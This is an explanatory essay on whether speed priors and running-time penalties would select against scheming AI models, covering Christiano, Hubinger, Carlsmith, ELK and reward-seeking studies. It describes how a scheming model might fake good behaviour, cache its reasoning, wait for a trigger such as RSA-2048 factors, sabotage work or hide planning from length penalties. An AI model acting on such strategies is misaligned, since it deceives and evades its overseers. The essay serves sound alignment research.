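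A model can use tokens that carry no information. Wu and colleagues trained models to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padding each number with zeros to a length of five or ten. With the longer padding, the ordinary model improved and got 99% of the five-digit products right, while the myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. The extra zeros gave the ordinary model more positions at which to prepare for later tokens. Myopic training did not reward this preparation, and the myopic model had to find the relevant digits in a longer input.

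A penalty on computation at one token can lead a model to do the work at earlier tokens. Length penalties count only the tokens a model writes, so they don't penalize work it does while reading the question. But the question's tokens, like filler tokens, give the model more positions to compute in and no more layers, so this early work can't lengthen the longest chain of steps before the first written token.

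Early exit has the opposite problem. A model that is certain of an easy word after a few layers skips the remaining ones, which might have computed something useful for a harder word later in the sentence. The confidence check at the easy word doesn't measure that loss. If larger models prepare more for later words, as the Pythia results suggest, they may also lose more by exiting early.

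## Whether a penalty on running time would select against scheming

A scheming model behaves well as a means to a goal of its own, so it has to work out that behaving well will help and keep checking whether the time has come to stop. An honest model already has the goal its trainers intended and can start on the task at once. If the extra reasoning takes time, a penalty on running time should favor the honest model. But a scheming model could reason once and store the conclusion, which takes almost no time to look up.

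### The reasoning an honest model can skip

The worry about scheming starts with penalties on description length. A short program can consist of a general search procedure and a simple goal, and *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019) argues that the shortest program for a hard enough task probably has this form. Most simple goals are not what trainers want, but a program with such a goal could still do well in training if passing training helped it achieve that goal later. This program saves bits by not storing the training goal, but it spends time working that goal out.

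Paul Christiano asked in *Open question* (2018) whether selecting only for efficiency would avoid scheming. More precisely, he asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be solving it only as a means to some other end. He suspected it could not. If part of a circuit computes whether to predict well, and the answer is always yes, a designer could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit is smaller, and it can never reach a different answer later.

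Christiano's replacement is itself a form of caching, one that stores the conclusion and deletes the reasoning and the goal it served. Caching helps a scheming model only if it keeps the goal.

This intuition is hard to prove. The natural proof would give a procedure for shrinking any scheming circuit, but cryptography could scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no efficient procedure would find the part to replace. Tasks that involve simulating people raise another problem. Suppose a circuit must predict what someone will answer after thinking for between one and ten minutes. The smallest circuit might always simulate ten minutes, because this saves the gates needed to pick out an earlier answer. The circuit makes no errors in training if the simulated person never uses the extra minutes to change an answer on questions that could appear there, but the person could still use them to change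 answers on other questions.

### Three programs

Christiano thought that nearly all realistic learning methods also favor short descriptions, so the practical question is how the two pressures combine. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three programs that do equally well in training. An honest program stores the training goal, or something close to it, and pursues it. A simple scheming program stores only a very simple goal of its own. Each time it runs, it has to work out that it must pass training to reach that goal, and then what training rewards. A fast scheming program stores both goals and checks which one to pursue. For example, it might behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Its trainers can't factor this number, so they can't test the program by showing it the factors.

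To compare the programs, suppose that their shared parts take a million steps to run, the training goal takes 1,000 bits, the scheming programs' own goal takes 50 bits, and the check takes 100 bits and 20 steps.

| Program | Bits beyond the shared parts | Steps beyond the shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 | 0 |
| Simple scheming | 50 | 10,000 |
| Fast scheming | 1,150 | 20 |

The honest program is shorter and faster than the fast scheming program, so it has the lower total penalty under any mixture of the penalties on length and running time. The simple scheming program is 950 bits shorter than the honest one but takes 10,000 more steps. The honest program has a lower total than the simple scheming program when the fixed penalty per step is above 0.095 bits.

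The simple scheming program has a much lower Kt cost. Adding 10,000 steps to a million raises the logarithm of its running time by only 0.014 bits, while its shorter goal saves 950 bits. Schmidhuber's speed prior counts length twice and favors scheming even more. The classic speed priors would therefore give almost no protection against scheming in this example. A penalty would have to weigh running time much more heavily to select against it.

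The gap of 950 bits may be an overestimate. A capable model probably already has a concept of what its trainers want, because the concept helps it predict their behavior. An honest program could then store a pointer to that concept instead of a full description. With a 60-bit pointer, the gap falls to ten bits and the threshold to 0.001 bits per step. Under Kt cost, ten bits are still enough to favor the scheming program.

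These comparisons assume that training finds the program with the lowest total. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* separately considers the possibility that a model acquires an unwanted goal before it knows it is in training, then behaves well so that training won't change that goal. A penalty on running time would still act against such a model, but gradient descent might have no easy way to turn it into an honest one.

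The effect of the penalty also depends on whether it applies to the average or the maximum running time. Suppose four questions take an honest model 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 10,000 steps. A scheming model could spend 1,000 extra steps on each of the three easier questions without raising its maximum above 10,000. Its average would rise from 5,500 to 6,250, so only a penalty on the average would penalize the extra work.

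*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes a training method that limits the maximum running time. A network that can repeat its layers starts with few repetitions, and the designer adds more until it performs well. The honest program needs the least time, so it should succeed first. But each repetition adds many steps at once. If a repetition adds 10,000 steps and scheming takes ten extra, then in about 99.9% of cases the first repetition that gives the honest program enough time also gives a scheming one enough. Early exit allows finer adjustments and comes closer to penalizing the average running time, but a scheming model might delay an easy part of its work to get more layers.

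### Storing the conclusion

Caching is the main objection to the argument that a penalty on running time would select against scheming. *Musings on the Speed Prior* says a scheming model with memory could "just cache its notion of the base objective" (what training rewards). In the example, a lookup of a few steps would replace the 10,000 steps.

If the model stores the conclusion in its weights, its description gets longer. The simple scheming program would then contain both goals and take 1,050 bits, 50 more than the honest program. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likewise notes in *Scheming AIs* (2023) that a stored conclusion may take up the same kind of space as a goal. Caching in the weights therefore removes both the scheming program's advantage in length and its disadvantage in speed. The honest program still scores slightly better, but a stronger penalty on running time can no longer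 widen the gap.

The remaining 50 bits are the scheming program's own goal, which may do nothing useful in training once the conclusion is stored. Carlsmith suggests that training might keep the conclusion and discard the goal that led to it, which would amount to Christiano's shortcut. Weight decay did something loosely similar in modular addition when it removed the remains of the memorized table of sums, but a goal could be much harder to separate from the rest of a model.

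Even if training did discard the goal, it might produce a model that values doing well in training for its own sake, rather than an honest one. *Scheming AIs* warns that a model that wants only reward can also fake good behavior, or even try to escape human control, if that would bring more reward.

A scheming model's check on whether to stop behaving well is harder to cache than its decision to behave well, because the right answer can change with each new input. Carlsmith expects these checks to take more reasoning than that decision, especially if trainers monitor the model closely and stage false opportunities to catch it. Too much checking leaves the model less capacity for its task, and training will penalize the lower performance. But if it checks too little, it may miss a real opportunity, and its work in the meantime may help people make AI safer.

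Sabotage during training would take still more computation. A model that inserts flaws into code, for instance, has to choose the flaws, avoid detection and keep its explanations consistent, while an honest model can simply report what it did. Carlsmith compares this to a spy on the Manhattan Project, who would find it harder to sabotage the work than to pretend to be loyal. But a scheming model does not need to sabotage anything during training. It can wait for an obvious opportunity, which takes little computation to check for. It could also check each input for a rough sign of an opportunity and reason at length only when it finds one.

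Memory that lasts from one training episode to the next weakens the argument most. (An episode is one complete exercise, such as a game or a conversation.) Suppose the simple scheming program has a memory, separate from its weights, that lasts for 1,000 episodes. It works out the training goal in the first episode and reads the result from memory in the others. Its weights contain only its own 50-bit goal, and its 10,000 extra steps average ten per episode. If we ignore lookup time, the penalty needed to favor the honest program rises from 0.095 bits per step to 95. Under a penalty that strong, training could easily replace much of the model's other computation with lookup tables.

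In this case the scheming program is shorter than the honest one and almost as fast, an advantage it can't get by storing the conclusion in its weights. Penalizing the time per move instead of per episode doesn't solve the problem, since a conclusion stored on the first move is available on all the later ones. A designer could avoid memory across episodes, as *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* recommends, or count the memory's contents as part of the model's description length. Carlsmith thinks a conclusion in memory might deserve the same treatment as one in the weights, though he allows there may be important differences. If the memory consists of written notes, people can also read them.

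### Ten steps in ten thousand

Carlsmith tried to estimate which matters more, the time that scheming takes or the simpler goal it allows. His example is a network with a trillion parameters and 1,000 layers that can perform about 10,000 serial steps on each input. If deciding to behave well takes ten steps, and the network can't start on its task until it has decided, the decision uses 0.1% of the available computation. He assumes that representing a concept like honesty takes at most a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the total. As fractions of their totals, the extra time is then 1,000 times the parameters saved. Carlsmith concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the simpler goal.

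Comparing percentages assumes that losing 1% of computation is about as bad as losing 1% of parameters. Other ways of weighing the two give very different answers. A million parameters can store about 3.6 million bits at the rate Morris and colleagues measured, so a penalty on the ten extra steps would have to exceed 360,000 bits per step to favor the honest model. Carlsmith also mentions estimates in which the simpler goal saves only about 100 parameters, which would lower the threshold to 36 bits per step. Under Kt cost, the ten steps would add only 0.0014 bits in total, so even the smaller saving would favor scheming.

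Carlsmith's assumption that the network has to wait for the decision also matters. A network can do many things in parallel, so the decision might occupy only part of its width, and the rest could work on the task. The decision might then not delay the answer at all. If it used a thousandth of the width for ten steps, it would take 0.0001% of the total computation, the same share as the saving in parameters.

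The effect of caching on the estimate depends on where the network stores the conclusion. If storing it in the weights takes a million parameters and looking it up takes one step, the time spent on it falls to 0.01% of computation, but the saving in parameters disappears. An honest network may also need a step to look up its goal, which would leave it almost equal to the scheming one.

If the network can reuse a conclusion without storing it in the weights, ten steps spread over 1,000 forward passes come to 0.0001% of the computation, which again equals the saving in parameters. A language model makes about 1,000 passes to write a page or two of text, and it can use attention to read the internal states from earlier passes. So even a model with no memory across episodes might reduce the decision's share of the computation to this level within a single long answer.

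The estimate leaves out the computation a scheming model would use to check for opportunities to scheme. A five-step check on every pass would take 0.05% of the computation, far more than the cached decision. The same check on one pass in a thousand would take 0.00005%. The speed argument therefore depends mostly on how often a scheming model must check and how much reasoning each check takes, and neither is known.

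Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy" and doubts that training would respond to such small differences. The size of the scratchpad a developer gives a model, or when training stops, could easily matter more. In that case, neither the speed argument nor the simplicity argument should much change anyone's estimate of how likely scheming is. His estimate in *Scheming AIs*, which also considers other arguments, was about 25%. It applied to a somewhat better than human-level model that pursued goals coherently and understood its situation, after ordinary training on long and varied real-world tasks.

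Carlsmith also considers how scheming might reduce performance without taking a measurable number of steps. He compares two equally clever people who must stack bricks for a million years. One loves the work, and the other does it to earn money for something else. The first might do better because all her habits and tastes concern bricks. Similarly, an honest model could store more rules of thumb that are directly useful for its task, and a penalty on running time generally favors such rules over flexible reasoning. Carlsmith considers this speculative and gives it little weight.

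### Getting a model to report what it knows

A related proposal penalizes running time to make a model answer questions truthfully, and here stored results help the honest model. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its trainers add a reporter, a component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. The reporter could read the answer from the predictor's internal state, which is called direct translation, or it could work out what a person watching the video would believe. If trainers can check answers only in situations they understand, both reporters do equally well in training, but they give different answers when a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera.

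Imitating a person's reasoning for every question seems to take more work than reusing results the predictor has already computed. The penalty covers only the reporter, so the reporter can use those results without being penalized for the work of producing them.

However, translation may take longer as the predictor grows, while the person's beliefs don't become more complicated. Suppose a predictor keeps track of 10¹³ variables, and whether the diamond is present depends on many of them. If imitating a person takes a billion steps, a translator that reads only a thousandth of the variables already takes ten times as long.

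*Eliciting latent knowledge* still considered this proposal more promising than its earlier ones. Nobody can draw every correct inference about a complicated scene, so an imitator could always reduce its errors by computing more, while a translator could use inferences the predictor had already made. For the penalty to help, the training questions must be hard enough that imitation takes a lot of computation, and direct translation must answer them with less. Questions about an encrypted message wouldn't work, since neither the imitator nor the translator could read it. Translation must also save more time than any other change to the imitator would.

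The report tries to strengthen the penalty by also counting the predictor's work up to the point where the reporter reads its results. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that a thief takes the diamond. An imitator normally has to wait until the predictor has also computed whether the video will later reveal the theft. But if the thief tampers with the camera first and decides later whether to steal, the predictor can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can predict whether that is true. The fastest reporter may then be one that answers with what people will believe.

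Another addition would check whether answers to many related questions are consistent. An imitator might have to consider a huge number of other situations to pass, while a translator could just report the facts. The report suggests that an imitator could probably find a way to appear consistent with less computation, but it does not settle whether some set of checks would give translation a lasting advantage.

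*Musings on the Speed Prior* expresses more doubt, because designers also need a penalty on description length to avoid lookup tables, and a translator for a complicated predictor could be much longer than an imitator. If the imitator is much simpler as well as faster, some other safeguards also fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers tests that would expose an imitator by checking whether it helps predict people. A scrambled imitator could escape detection by being little help with those predictions, and still be simpler and faster than a translator. Friedl et al. (2026) have since formally defined the problem using causal influence diagrams, which represent how an agent's decisions depend on variables in its environment.

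### When the smallest circuit has to search

Hubinger's answer to Christiano was that the smallest circuit can produce deceptive behavior if it has to learn while it runs. Consider a large collection of tasks, such as classifying a new image after seeing a few labeled examples. Hubinger makes two assumptions about this collection:

- The smallest circuit that reaches a certain average performance searches for a policy that suits each task and then runs it.
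- For at least one task, the policy that it finds is deceptive.

The proof combines the collection into a single task. Each episode begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, and the circuit cannot switch to another. The average reward on the combined task therefore equals the average over the collection, so the smallest circuit that reaches the required average is the same for both. By assumption, this circuit runs a deceptive policy whenever the episode draws the bad task. The combined task is therefore a single task whose smallest such circuit behaves deceptively.

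A commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive", so it would work equally well for any other property, such as printing an even number. It also doesn't require the circuit to search. It shows only that a collection of tasks with a deceptive smallest circuit exists if and only if a single such task exists. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the assumptions. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it, but said that the story about search explains why its assumptions might be true.

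The story is plausible because a quick search doesn't usually find the fastest program. Suppose a circuit tests 1,000 candidate policies at 1,000 steps each, for a total of a million steps, and then runs the winner once. Testing another 1,000 candidates might find a policy that runs in half the time, but this would take another million steps to save 500. The penalty on the circuit's total running time therefore barely favors fast policies. It favors policies that are easy to find, which are likely to be simple, and Hubinger expects simple policies for hard tasks to be deceptive.

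His first assumption may also be wrong, because the circuit could contain good policies from the start. Whether it would depends on how many tasks there are and how much they have in common. Even if both assumptions hold, the proof gives no estimate of how common such tasks are. Hubinger concluded only that penalizing time can't be the whole solution. He later noted that penalties on description length have a similar weakness, because the simplest search procedure may use a different measure of simplicity from the penalty that selected it.

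Several proposals try to extend the penalty to the inner search. One allows only tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate sends its output to a single place. Separate tasks then can't share any gates, so the smallest tree must contain the smallest tree for each task. But a tree also can't reuse an intermediate result, which rules out caching. If each of 21 steps uses the previous result twice, the tree needs over a million copies of the first step.

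Another proposal penalizes the testing of candidates less, so that the running time of the chosen policy makes up more of the total penalty. A model could defeat this by disguising other calculations as tests. A more direct method has the model write out the policy it found and penalizes only that policy's running time. If the model has already seen the question, it can work out the answer during the unpenalized search and write a policy that just prints it. The penalty would again favor precomputation, this time within a single question.

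The people or systems that judge the model's answers may be able to steer it toward safe searches. Suppose that developers find a search method that is competitive and safe, and that the judges know why it is safe. When a policy found by this method disagrees with one found by an unsafe method, the judges should trust the policy from the safe method more. Training would then reward the model for using the safe method in its own searches. This could work only if such a method exists and the judges can tell which method the model used.

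### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Nobody appears to have trained models with a penalty on running time and measured whether they schemed less. The closest experiments concern reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does it. Reward-seeking requires some of the same extra reasoning as scheming, but no hidden long-term goal.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking. But reasoning about the grader may earn a model more reward,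 so the result doesn't show how training affects reasoning that takes time and earns no reward.

Models can do far more of this reasoning than Carlsmith's ten steps. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, before alignment training, responded to almost any interaction by reasoning at great length about what its environment was really for, including what its trainers would want it to think they wanted. Much of this reasoning looks unnecessary, but training had evidently not removed it. OpenAI has also studied an increase in reasoning about training and evaluation in current frontier models, and says that awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests.

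Varied training may make reasoning about reward more worthwhile. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical model to compare this reasoning with behaviors that earn reward without it. In this model, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it starts out very improbable, provided the environments are diverse enough. Reasoning about what the grader rewards can help in every environment, whereas a habit that works in one may be useless in another. Designers who penalize running time to remove this reasoning also need varied data to keep the penalty from selecting lookup tables, but that variety could strengthen the reasoning.

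It is also unclear how much ordinary training penalizes slow reasoning. In a discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a commenter argued that training can select against slow reasoning only if the slowness lowers reward. This fits a standard transformer, where leaving layers unused saves no computation. Scheming would then be at a disadvantage only when it used capacity the model needed for its task, which is more likely on hard problems than on easy ones.

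A length penalty applies to written reasoning, but a decision that takes ten short steps could fit inside a single forward pass, where the penalty doesn't apply. The penalty might then remove written evidence of scheming without removing the scheming. Carlsmith suggests making models plan in writing that people can read, but a strong length penalty would push models to write less of their planning down.

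Researchers could test parts of the argument on current models. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes measuring how long models take to rederive a fact that they could have stored. A more direct experiment would give models a hidden goal, then continue training them with and without a penalty on running time. Giving some of the models memory across episodes would show whether caching protects the goal from the penalty.
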